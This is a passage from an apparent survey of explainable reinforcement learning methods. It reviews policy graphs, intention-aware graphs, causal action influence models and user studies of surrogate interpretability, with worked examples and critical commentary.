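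The explanation for this improvement is puzzling because, under the paper's definitions, a tilted pole with any nonzero angular velocity already counts as either falling or stabilising. "Stuck" can therefore apply only when the angular velocity is exactly zero, which should almost never happen. Either the code used looser definitions or something else caused the improvement.

Climent and colleagues used all 12 predicates to build graphs for 105 agents trained for different lengths of time. The table shows how often each kind of policy kept the pole up for 200 steps.

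| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Agent or graph, chosen at random at each step | 72.95% |
| Agent or a random action, chosen at random at each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions | 0.00% |

The graph did almost as well as the agent on average, but for agents with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, it succeeded more often than the agent it came from. The mixed policy did worse than either of its parts, which suggests that the two sometimes follow incompatible courses. When the agent and the graph faced the same starting conditions, the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph approximates the agent's general strategy but may not explain its behaviour precisely in every run.

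Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applied the same test to Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They built graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. Their surrogate samples each action from the probabilities in the graph, so it also reproduces some of the agent's variability. The simplest of their four discretisers records what the agent is holding, the state of the pots, and the next move towards each kind of item. The second adds what the partner is holding, the third the direction of the partner, and the fourth both.

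In one layout, a counter separates the cooks, and one has to pass onions and dishes to the other. An agent trained to work with an imitation of human players earned an average of 108 with its partner. The two discretisers that left out the partner's direction produced surrogates that earned nothing. With the direction included, the surrogate earned about as much as the agent, and with both additions it earned 8.6 more. The failures showed that the partner's direction was missing, which a reader of the graph might not have noticed. As with other surrogates that outscore their agents, the higher score does not make the fourth graph a better explanation.

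### What a finer description costs

The entropy of a node measures how uncertain its future is. The unit is the bit: a certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin toss has 1. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues divide it into two parts. Action entropy is the uncertainty about what the agent will do:

Hₐ(s) = −Σ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

where the sum runs over the actions. Next-state entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the action is known:

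H_w(s) = −Σ P(a|s) Σ P(s′|a, s) log₂ P(s′|a, s)

where the outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the next states. Adding the two gives the entropy of P(s′, a|s).

In the ten-step graph, the agent pushes left on two of the three visits to "recovering from the right", so the action entropy of that node is 0.92 bits. A push to the left leads to one of two equally likely states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, while a push to the right leads to only one state, which is 0 bits. The node's next-state entropy is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or 0.67 bits. Averaged over all ten steps, the action entropy is 0.28 bits and the next-state entropy is 0.75 bits.

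Now suppose the agent pushed left when the pole was recovering fast (steps 3 and 4) and right when it was recovering slowly (step 9). If the discretiser distinguishes fast from slow recovery, every node has only one action, and the action entropy drops to 0. But a pole falling to the right has three possible next states instead of two, and the average next-state entropy rises to 0.95 bits. The finer graph explains the agent's choices better but predicts the next node with less certainty.

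The Overcooked results show the same trade-off. The table is for the agent trained with imitated humans in a small shared kitchen, where the agent and its partner earned an average of 251.

| Description of the state | Action entropy | Next-state entropy | Surrogate's reward minus agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own situation only | 1.46 | 0.52 | −61.0 |
| Adding what the partner holds | 1.41 | 0.74 | −34.7 |
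| Adding the partner's direction | 1.38 | 0.72 | −25.3 |
| Adding both | 1.31 | 0.90 | −7.4 |

Extra detail helps only if the agent's behaviour depends on it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues included an agent that acts entirely at random. With all four discretisers, its action entropy stayed close to 2.58 bits, the maximum for six actions. Its surrogates received almost exactly the same reward as the agent, so a small gap in reward doesn't show that a graph captures any pattern in the agent's behaviour.

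Entropy can also be misleadingly low. The node for slow recovery has an action entropy of 0 because the log contains only one visit to it. If every recorded state had its own node and none repeated, both entropies would be 0 and the graph would be a copy of the log. A finer discretiser therefore needs more data. The two variables about the partner have five and eight values, so they allow up to 40 times as many described states, although many combinations never occur. An average over visits can also hide uncertainty in a rare state where the choice matters greatly, which is one reason Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add hypotheses about the agent's goals.

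### Several agents at once

Each Overcooked graph covers one cook and treats the other as part of the environment. If a single controller directs the whole team, researchers can build one graph of the team's joint states and actions. Under a decentralised policy, each agent acts on its own observations, and the agents may not share a clock. Without a shared clock, the logs contain the order of each agent's own tasks, but not always which of two agents finished first.

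Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise such a team with a Hasse diagram, which shows only the ordering that can be established from the logs. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then helps robot 2 lift a beam, robot 2 puts out a fire before lifting the beam, and robot 3 rescues a victim elsewhere. The algorithm goes through each robot's tasks in order. It creates a node for each new task, adds the robot's name to the existing node if another robot shares the task, and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task. It then deletes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. In the finished diagram, arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the beam, but no arrow connects the rubble with the fire, and the victim is not linked to the beam.

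The method answers questions using a collection of these diagrams, one for each episode. If asked "When do robots 1 and 2 lift the beam?", it would answer that the rubble and fire tasks must come first, and that the rescue may also need to come first. "May" means only that the logs do not determine the order, so it can apply to unrelated tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, one such explanation contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

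Boggess and colleagues compared the size of their diagrams with that of separate policy graphs for each agent, shown side by side.

| Task | Agents | Nodes in a Hasse diagram | Nodes in the separate graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 8 | 534 |
| Foraging | 9 | 10 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Opening doors | 7 | 7 | 265 |

The difference is smaller than it looks, because each diagram covers one episode and the separate graphs cover 100. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so the full set has about 800 nodes, more than the separate graphs. A single diagram still records compactly and accurately how the team cooperated in one episode, which the separate graphs do not show. Boggess and colleagues suggest using the most frequent diagram to represent the policy, but when all the diagrams differ, none is more frequent than the others.

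The certain conditions also come from the order of events. A team that always happens to put out the fire before lifting the beam would get the same explanation as a team that cannot lift the beam until the fire is out.

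## Why the agent acted: intentions and causes

A policy graph can describe most of an agent's behaviour without showing the one decision that earns the reward. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that is red 45% of the time, yellow 50% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Moving up on green earns a reward, moving up on red incurs a penalty, and no other move does either. The agent follows an optimal policy in which it always moves up on green, always moves left on yellow, and picks left, down or right at random on red.

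Suppose a discretiser can describe only two states, so it has to merge yellow with one of the other colours. For each of the two possible graphs, the table shows the action entropy, or uncertainty about the agent's next action.

| Described states | Entropy of each node (bits) | Average over time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Green; yellow or red | 0; 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Red; yellow or green | 1.58; 0.44 | 0.95 |

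Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report averages of 0.89 and 0.71, but the ranking is the same. The graph that merges green with yellow has the lower average entropy, so it ranks as the better one. In that graph, the agent moves up on only one in 11 visits to the merged node. A surrogate that samples its actions from the graph would therefore move up on only 9% of green lights and miss 91% of the reward. A surrogate that samples from the other graph would miss none of the reward, because that graph is uncertain only about choices that don't affect it.

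VIPER uses the agent's Q-values to identify which choices matter, but someone with only a log of the agent's behaviour doesn't have those values. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues instead have a person suggest what the agent might be trying to achieve, and then test the suggestion against the log.

An action can be explained by what triggered it or by what it was for. A cook who puts a pot on the hob could explain that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, but most cooks would say they are making pasta. Psychological research cited by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give reasons of this second kind. Surrogates such as trees, rules and ordinary policy graphs describe triggers. Zhang and colleagues have a language model infer a likely purpose from the tests on a tree's path, but they note that a tree does not explicitly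 model causes.

### Desires and intention values

An intention-aware policy graph adds hypothesised goals to an ordinary policy graph. Each goal, called a desire, consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils it in those states. For example, if a cook's hypothesised desire is to serve soup, S_d contains the states in which the cook holds soup and faces the serving counter, and a_d is "interact".

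Two probabilities give a first check of a desire. P(s ∈ S_d) is how often the agent is in a position to fulfil it, and P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) is how often it then does so. Both concern only the moment of fulfilment, which is a small part of most episodes. The intention value extends the analysis to earlier states:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path in the graph that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. The intention value is therefore the probability that an agent starting from s will fulfil the desire.

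Take a cleaning robot with three described states and the hypothesis that it wants to dock when it is at the charger.

| State | Action | Next state | P(s′, a\|s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Head for the charger | At the charger | 0.5 |
| Cleaning | Vacuum | Cleaning | 0.4 |
| Cleaning | Vacuum | Stuck | 0.1 |
| At the charger | Dock | Cleaning | 0.8 |
| At the charger | Drive off | Cleaning | 0.2 |
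| Stuck | Any | Stuck | 1 |

The algorithm works backwards from the desire. It first gives "at the charger" a value of 0.8, the probability of docking there. It then passes this amount to every state that can lead to the charger, multiplied by the probability of the step, so "cleaning" receives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It passes each new amount back in the same way. The 0.4 adds 0.16 to "cleaning", which can follow itself, and 0.08 to "at the charger", because the robot sometimes drives off and resumes cleaning. The algorithm never passes an amount back through the docking step, because it would then calculate the expected number of dockings, which can exceed 1. It ignores amounts below a limit, usually 0.0001. The values settle at 0.96 at the charger, 0.8 while cleaning and 0 when stuck.

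The definition has no deadline, so if the robot could always free itself, it would eventually dock from every state and every exact intention value would be 1. In a large graph, the cutoff for small amounts leaves out many long, improbable paths, so it acts as an unstated deadline and affects the results.

Saulières describes a related method that learns a table of success probabilities alongside the agent's Q-function. An analyst can calculate intention values without access to training, including for goals the designers never considered.

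A low intention value is weak evidence that an agent intends something. The user therefore sets a commitment threshold C, and the method attributes an intention only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues then calculate interpretability, the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention, and reliability, the average intention value during that time.

Suppose the robot spends half its time cleaning, a quarter at the charger and a quarter stuck. With C at 0.5, interpretability is 75% and reliability is 85%. Raising C to 0.9 leaves only the time at the charger, so interpretability falls to 25% and reliability rises to 96%.

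### What, how and why

The graph can be used to answer three questions about a state. To answer "What do you intend to do?", the method lists every desire whose intention value reaches the threshold. While the robot is cleaning, the answer is "dock", with a value of 0.8.

Two algorithms answer the question "How do you plan to do it?" The simpler one repeatedly moves to the next state with the highest intention value until the agent can fulfil the desire. For the robot, it gives the answer "head for the charger, then dock". This forecast is optimistic because it always assumes the best recorded outcome, however rare. The other algorithm samples paths at random from the graph. It counts a path as a success if it reaches a state in S_d and as a failure if the intention value drops below C. About 83% of the robot's paths from "cleaning" would succeed and 17% would end with the robot stuck. The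 success rate is higher than the intention value of 0.8 because a path counts as a success as soon as the robot reaches the charger, even though the robot may then drive off.

For "Why do you take action a?", the method calculates how much the action is expected to change the intention value:

Σ P(s′|a, s) I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Heading for the charger raises the value by 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16, so the answer is that the robot does it in order to dock. Vacuuming leaves the robot cleaning in four cases out of five and stuck in the fifth, so it changes the value by 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.16. When the expected change is not positive, the method checks whether the action is a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket to get rich, by calculating the chance of an increase and its likely size. Vacuuming can at best leave the value unchanged, so the method classes it as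 unintentional. This means only that it does not further any desire on the list. Adding a desire to clean the floor would correct the answer.

A less obvious weakness of the formula is that it compares an action with the agent's own average behaviour. This is because the formula is the advantage of the action, as defined earlier, with fulfilment of the desire as the only reward. If the robot always headed for the charger, that action would be its average behaviour, and the expected change would be 0. The more consistently an agent pursues a goal, the less its actions seem to further that goal. In one Overcooked state, where the intention value for serving soup was 0.82, the answer for "interact" was a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of just 0.01.

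### Intentions in a simulated kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three desires in Overcooked: starting a soup by putting an onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already has some, and delivering soup. They set the threshold at 0.5.

The results varied widely between kitchens. In the layout where a counter separates the cooks, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a 91% probability of fulfilling it. In the small shared kitchen, the cooks specialised, and the agents that delivered soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time and seemed idle for most of the rest. The cooks on the far side of the counter had no attributed intentions because they could not reach a pot or the serving area. Explaining their behaviour would require attributing other desires to them, such as passing an onion across the counter.

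The method also helped reveal a failure that was not visible in the reward. In a layout where each cook has a separate work area, one pair earned an average reward of 102. According to the log, one of the two was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concluded that its partner had done all the work.

Reliability means little without the interpretability figure. Even an agent that acted at random had surprisingly high reliability. In some states, random actions are likely to fulfil a desire eventually, for instance because little else can happen there. The method attributes an intention only in those states, and the random agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in them in the small kitchen. Reliability also averages only values that have passed the threshold C, so when C is 0.5 it cannot be below 50% for any agent.

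Reliability is also forecast from the graph rather than counted from fulfilled intentions in new episodes, so it may be wrong if the future depends on something the described states leave out. Plotting the intention values over an episode is a more direct check, because it shows whether the agent then does what the values predict.

Such a plot can also show periods when an agent has no attributed intention. In one episode with the separating counter, such a period lasted about 80 steps. Both pots contained finished soup, but the agent's partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of the dish the agent needed. The agent's behaviour looked aimless because it could do nothing useful. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that this agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner.

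The researchers also examined a state in which a cook stands in front of a finished pot, holding a dish. The cook's intention value for serving the soup was only 0.505, even though it seems certain to serve. They traced this to the partner, who was close to the dishes and often fetched one as well. The cook then frequently left the serving to the partner.

### Intentions in city traffic

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recordings of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. Eleven predicates describe the car's speed, its position in the lane, nearby pedestrians and similar facts. A desire can have several suitable actions here. For example, the car can brake or stop to let a pedestrian cross. Montese and colleagues also defined unsafe desires, such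 as ignoring a stop sign. The table shows some results with a threshold of 0.5.

| Desire | Share of time attributed | Probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The overall figures are less impressive than they look because most attributed intentions are to keep to the lane. This desire applies when the car is moving forward in its lane with no turn ahead, and the car fulfils it by going straight, accelerating or braking, which covers almost anything a car normally does in that situation.

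The safe and unsafe categories also overlap. Their shares add up to 81.6%, but the car had at least one kind of intention 75.7% of the time, so it had both 5.9% of the time. Nearly every state with an unsafe intention also had a safe one. For example, a car that drives straight past a stop sign is also keeping to its lane.

The narrower desires are more useful for finding cases to investigate. The graph gives a 16.4% probability that the car will not slow down or stop after the method attributes an intention to let a pedestrian cross. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car may have been steering around people, or that the people may have been outside its lane. The predicate for pedestrians does not distinguish these cases. At night, the method never attributed an intention to obey or ignore a stop sign. The car's vision or the labels could be at fault, or the night recordings may come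 from areas without stop signs.

In one recording, the car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in without signalling, and it brakes. The method attributes the braking to a 20% probability that it will raise the intention to change to the left lane by 0.008. This doesn't explain the braking, because the car was presumably avoiding a collision and nobody had included that in the list of desires. Comparing intentions with events was useful in the same recording, however. The car began its lane change earlier than its intention values suggested, and Montese and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a lane divider missing from the data set's map.

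### Action influence models

Another way to explain an action's purpose is to describe its effects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this with a structural causal model, which has variables, arrows from causes to effects, and equations that calculate each effect from its causes. The paper's version, called an action influence model, attaches an action to each arrow and gives each variable a separate equation for every action that affects it.

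The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, with nine variables and four actions. A person draws the arrows in advance. When the agent trains soldiers, for instance, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the size of its army. The size of the army affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys, which determines the reward.

During the agent's training, software records each state, action, reward and next state, and fits the equations to these data by regression. Each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took, such as building a supply depot. Linear equations were accurate enough in most of the tasks.

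To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports only the immediate effect and the variables closest to the reward. The resulting answer is that the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

To answer "Why didn't you build barracks?", the method uses the equations to estimate the state in which building barracks would be the best choice. In the paper's example, that state has three supply depots and the actual state has one. The method bases its answer only on this difference, so the answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal.

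Madumal and colleagues first tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, assuming that the agent would take the action with the largest predicted effect. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 83.8% in cart-pole and 56.9% for a two-legged walker. The method could not handle the walker's continuous actions well.

They then ran a study with 120 people, divided equally into four groups. All watched clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group received no explanations, and another was told which variable each action was likely to increase. The other two received explanations from the causal model, in either a standard or a more detailed version. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

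| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the standard causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version did not differ significantly from those of any other group. The means hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", so the standard explanations helped people get about five and a half clips right instead of a little over four. Participants also rated the standard explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

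The study shows that the explanations helped people predict this agent, but not whether they learned about the agent or about StarCraft II in general. Most participants rated themselves as having little experience of the game. Someone who learns that an army needs barracks and supply depots can better predict any competent player, without learning anything specific to this agent.

A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model the environment, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. It therefore adds a small decision tree fitted to the agent's actions. The explanation of an action consists of the goal and the variables that the tree tests on the path to that action, limited to those that also lie on the action's causal chain. In one example, the tree tests the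 numbers of soldiers and barracks, and the explanation mentions only the soldiers.

Filtering this way makes explanations shorter but can remove evidence of a fault. An agent may have learned to rely on something irrelevant to its goal, like the driver who chose a route by the temperature. If the tree included the temperature, the filter would delete it, because the person who drew the causal graph would not have linked it to the route.

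The follow-up's method also predicts a later action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. The idea came from 240 explanations that people wrote about agents, many of which mentioned a future action. In a study with 90 participants, the combined method did better than two baselines.

### Goals and graphs supplied by the analyst

Both methods depend on a person's ideas about the task, either as a list of desires or as a causal graph, so an explanation may reflect what the analyst expects a sensible agent to do. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that desires come from the human habit of reading purposes into behaviour, but reply that their method turns these guesses into hypotheses that data can contradict. For example, one Overcooked agent never delivered soup when it could, which counts strongly against the idea that it wanted to. Madumal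 and colleagues similarly argue that a person can easily specify the direction of each causal arrow by hand and test it with data.

This reply only partly succeeds. We can see from a log that the cleaning robot doesn't dock when it could, but we can't use the log to distinguish between purposes that lead to the same behaviour. A robot that docks to recharge and one that docks to get out of people's way may produce identical logs. Telling them apart would take an experiment, such as placing the robot near the charger with a full battery.

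If the list of desires is long enough, or includes desires as broad as keeping to the lane, almost all behaviour will seem purposeful. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues see no drawback in adding desires, because more states then have an attributed intention and reliability does not suffer, but the random agent is a useful control. If a new desire greatly increases the share of the random agent's behaviour that the method can explain, that desire is too easy to fulfil.

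A good statistical fit is also weak evidence for a causal graph. In a typical game, the numbers of barracks and soldiers rise together, so an equation that predicts barracks from soldiers might fit the records about as well as one that predicts soldiers from barracks.

Some later methods learn the causal structure from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents one that needs no graph from experts and can handle continuous actions. The model that explains the agent's decisions can also be used to train it, which ties the explanations more closely to the decisions. This benefit does not extend to agents already trained another way.

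A high intention value may also reflect the environment more than the agent. If the floor sloped towards the charger, even a robot that moved at random might usually dock. To account for this, one could compare the robot's probability of docking with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve from the same state. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes separate measures of agency and intention for agents in Markov decision processes, and a way to generate counterfactual scenarios. These are meant to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

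### Why frequencies cannot answer "why not?"

"Why did the car brake instead of driving on?" is partly a question about what would have happened if it had driven on. A policy graph gives the probability of each next state after each action, but these probabilities come from occasions when the agent chose that action. Those occasions may differ from the one in question, so the probabilities may be wrong for this one.

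Suppose a node covers 1,000 moments in which a car is driving along its lane, and no predicate records whether there is an obstacle ahead. In 100 of these moments there is an obstacle, and the car brakes every time but still hits it five times. In the other 900, the car drives on and hits nothing. In the graph, braking leads to a collision 5% of the time and driving on never does, so driving on appears safer. But driving on towards an obstacle would nearly always have caused a collision.

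The obstacle affects both the car's choice and the outcome. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, P(s′|a, s) is how often s′ follows when the agent chooses a in state s, and P(s′|do(a), s) is how often s′ would follow if somebody forced the agent to take a in that state. The two are guaranteed to be equal only when nothing outside the state description influences both the action and the outcome.

Adding a predicate for obstacles would fix that problem, but the new node for "obstacle ahead" would contain 100 cases of braking and none of driving on, so the log would have no information about driving on in that situation. In general, the more consistently an agent acts, the less information its log contains about the actions it rejects.

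Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that policy graphs cannot answer counterfactual questions. They suggest instead asking why the agent takes each of the two actions and comparing the answers. This works only if the agent has sometimes taken both. For the cook in front of the finished pot, the log contained only three of the six possible actions. With a simulator, researchers could put the agent in the same situation, make it take one of the missing actions and record what follows.

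Action influence models give an answer even for actions that the agent never took in a particular state, because their equations accept any values. Such an answer is an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on whether the causal graph is correct and whether the same equations hold in states unlike the recorded ones.

"Why not?" can also mean "What would have had to be different for the agent to drive on?", which is a question about the policy, not the environment. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* uses the fitted tree to answer it, by finding which tests would need to have different results to reach the other action. Checking that the answer also holds for the agent requires changing the state accordingly and querying the agent.

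## Whether people can read and use the surrogate

Researchers often call a surrogate interpretable because it is a tree, a program or a graph, without testing whether people can read it. User studies are rare in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of Milani and colleagues' survey found them in only 16 of 74 papers.

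"Interpretable" can refer to three different abilities:

- Tracing a decision: a person can work out by hand which action the surrogate outputs in a given state.
- Taking in the whole model: a person can read all of it and form an overall picture of the policy.
- Predicting or correcting the agent: a person does this better after seeing the surrogate than before.

A surrogate can be easy to trace without being easy to understand as a whole or useful for predicting the agent. A tree with 1,800 tests and a depth of 15 is easy to trace, but nobody can understand all of it at once. The rule "always push right" is easy to trace and understand, but it is useless for predicting what a good cart-pole agent will do.

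### Counting nodes

Many papers measure a tree's readability by its number of nodes, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to trace a decision. In a balanced tree with 127 tests, each decision takes only seven. Two trees with the same number of nodes can also take very different amounts of reading. Suppose each has seven tests and eight leaves. If the tree is balanced, every decision takes three tests. If it is lopsided, the first test might settle 90% of the states the agent visits while the rest take up to seven tests, so the average decision takes at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 tests.

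The number of nodes matters more for questions about the whole policy. To find out whether a cart-pole tree ever pushes left while the pole leans right, a reader has to check every leaf that such a state could reach. Node counts are still only a rough measure, because a test on a weighted sum of eight features counts as one node, the same as a test on a single feature.

### Measuring readability without people

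User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two measures that a computer can calculate. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, they use the time a program takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole model. They take this distinction from Zachary Lipton, who argued that people might find a compact neural network easier to read as a whole than a very deep tree.

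The method has four steps:

1. They take trained networks from a public collection. The 16 tasks consist of eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games in which the policy receives the positions of objects instead of pixels.
2. They distil the networks into linear models, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. There are 15 variants, including trees with 4 to 128 nodes.
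3. They rewrite each model as plain Python code that carries out every operation in sequence. They call this "unfolding".
4. They run the programs on the same processors and record the time per action and the size.

Unfolding matters because software libraries can carry out many multiplications at once, which hides differences in complexity. Without unfolding, models of the same type scored almost the same even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

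One unfolded program is a linear policy for Mountain Car. It calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v and chooses the action with the highest score.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Do not push | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 |

For a car near the bottom of the valley (x = −0.5) moving right at 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can trace these decisions, but it takes more work to see that, in this part of the valley, the program tends to push the car in the direction it is already moving.

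Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control, 5,000 for the robots and 400 for the Atari games. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the original network. DAgger produced better surrogates than behaviour cloning on classic control and the robots. Surrogates usually scored close to the network on classic control, but typically scored well below 0.5 on the robots and the Atari games.

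The types of model ranked differently on speed and on size. Trees computed actions faster than neural networks, because a tree follows only one path for each decision and a network uses all its weights. But a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No type of model was best on every task. A small network offered the best combination of reward and readability on Lunar Lander, whichever measure the researchers used, and a tree did on Pong. None of the models solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state. In general, the number of state features was the best predictor of how readable a good surrogate would be.

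Kohler and colleagues didn't test their measures on people. They argue that the measures give results similar to those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. But this agreement is weak evidence, because few results could have counted against the measures. The researchers justify unfolding partly by pointing out that, without unfolding, the measures contradict user studies. And where size favours networks over trees, they cite Lipton's argument instead of the user studies.

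A processor also differs from a human reader in that it can multiply 22.592 by 0.02 almost as easily as it compares two numbers. Renaming a variable from "s[1]" to "velocity" makes a program longer but easier to read. Loops add another difficulty because the length of the unfolded code can change from one state to the next. Kohler and colleagues suggest that a person may have to reread a policy at every step of an episode, so the total effort could matter more than the effort per decision.

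Neither measure depends on the agent, so a program that always pushes right would get an excellent score on both. At best, the measures indicate how easily someone can trace a surrogate's decisions or understand the whole model.

### Tracing a tree

Silva and colleagues' 2019 paper on trees trained with gradients includes a user study comparing a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. Their interpretability differed significantly (p < 0.001), with the tree and the list ahead of the network. Participants had to work out the next action from the model itself, so the study supports the claim that people can trace a tree's decisions more easily than a network's.

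The best format may depend on the reader. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared trees, programs and text as explanations of a policy. People predicted the policy's actions more accurately with a tree, but they preferred a modified version of the text. Participants with little computing experience also predicted better with that text. People had first described the policies in ordinary language, and reinforcement learning had then improved them. Because the policies were trees from the start, the explanations avoided most of the mismatch that arises when a tree imitates a neural network.

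In the *ReShap* user study, 50 participants saw a decision tree and four states from Ms. Pac-Man, and were asked to work out the tree's action in each state. An answer was correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the agent would have acted differently. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The study had no comparison group, so it has no effect size and cannot show that the tree is easier to follow than any other model.

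The participants may not even have seen the tree that the paper evaluates. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. But the worked example for the paper's PPO tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. The questions fit the tree in the earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which came from only 36 boundary states. On the path in that paper's example, the tree makes three comparisons:

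- feature 12 ≤ 14,173.283
- feature 4 ≤ 2,304.729
- feature 2 ≤ 6,694.608

In the second question, the three values are 6,892.513, 765.015 and 6,187.522. All three comparisons are true, so the answer is action 7. Because the features have no known meaning, someone could work this out without knowing Ms. Pac-Man and would learn nothing about the game or the agent. The study therefore tests only whether people can trace a decision.

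### Reading a policy graph

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS, their method for making labelled policy graphs, on 163 crowd workers. Each participant saw a single frame from Mountain Car and either one of three graphs or no graph. Those with a graph first chose the node that matched the frame. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked which action the agent would probably take next.

| Graph | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
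|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

CAPS did significantly better than each alternative (p ≤ 0.01). The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but its results table lists 70% and 16%.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the graph helps. Mountain Car has three actions, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. Only 3% of people without a graph were right, so the agent must have acted against most people's intuition in these frames. Liu and colleagues chose the three frames by hand, and chose Mountain Car because its agents can behave in surprising ways. People would need the graph less in more ordinary situations.

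Of the three graphs, only the CAPS graph had nodes described in words. The study therefore shows that people can match a situation to a described node, but not that CAPS groups states better than the other methods do. Participants could also look at the graph while answering and read the action off it. This is good evidence that people can trace a decision in the graph, but weaker evidence that they understood the graph as a whole or could predict the agent without it.

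In a second study, about 50 students used CAPS graphs that also showed the expected number of remaining steps and the probability of failure. They could ask "what if" questions, and they rated their confidence in understanding the agent before and after. For Mountain Car, confidence rose for 21 of 44 students, fell for eight and stayed the same for 15. Every student whose confidence changed correctly answered the question about the agent's next action, so the changes did not reflect differences in that skill. The study had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from spending more time on the task.

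### Testing whether people can predict the agent

Someone who traces a surrogate without error, and relies on nothing else, predicts the agent's actions as often as the surrogate matches them. The Road Runner tree had a fidelity of 54.7%, so its reader would be wrong about 45% of the time.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. For the power-grid tree, always predicting the agent's most common action would have matched the agent almost as often as the tree did. A study of this tree would therefore need a comparison group that was told only which action was most common. Otherwise, researchers could credit the tree with predictions that people could make without it.

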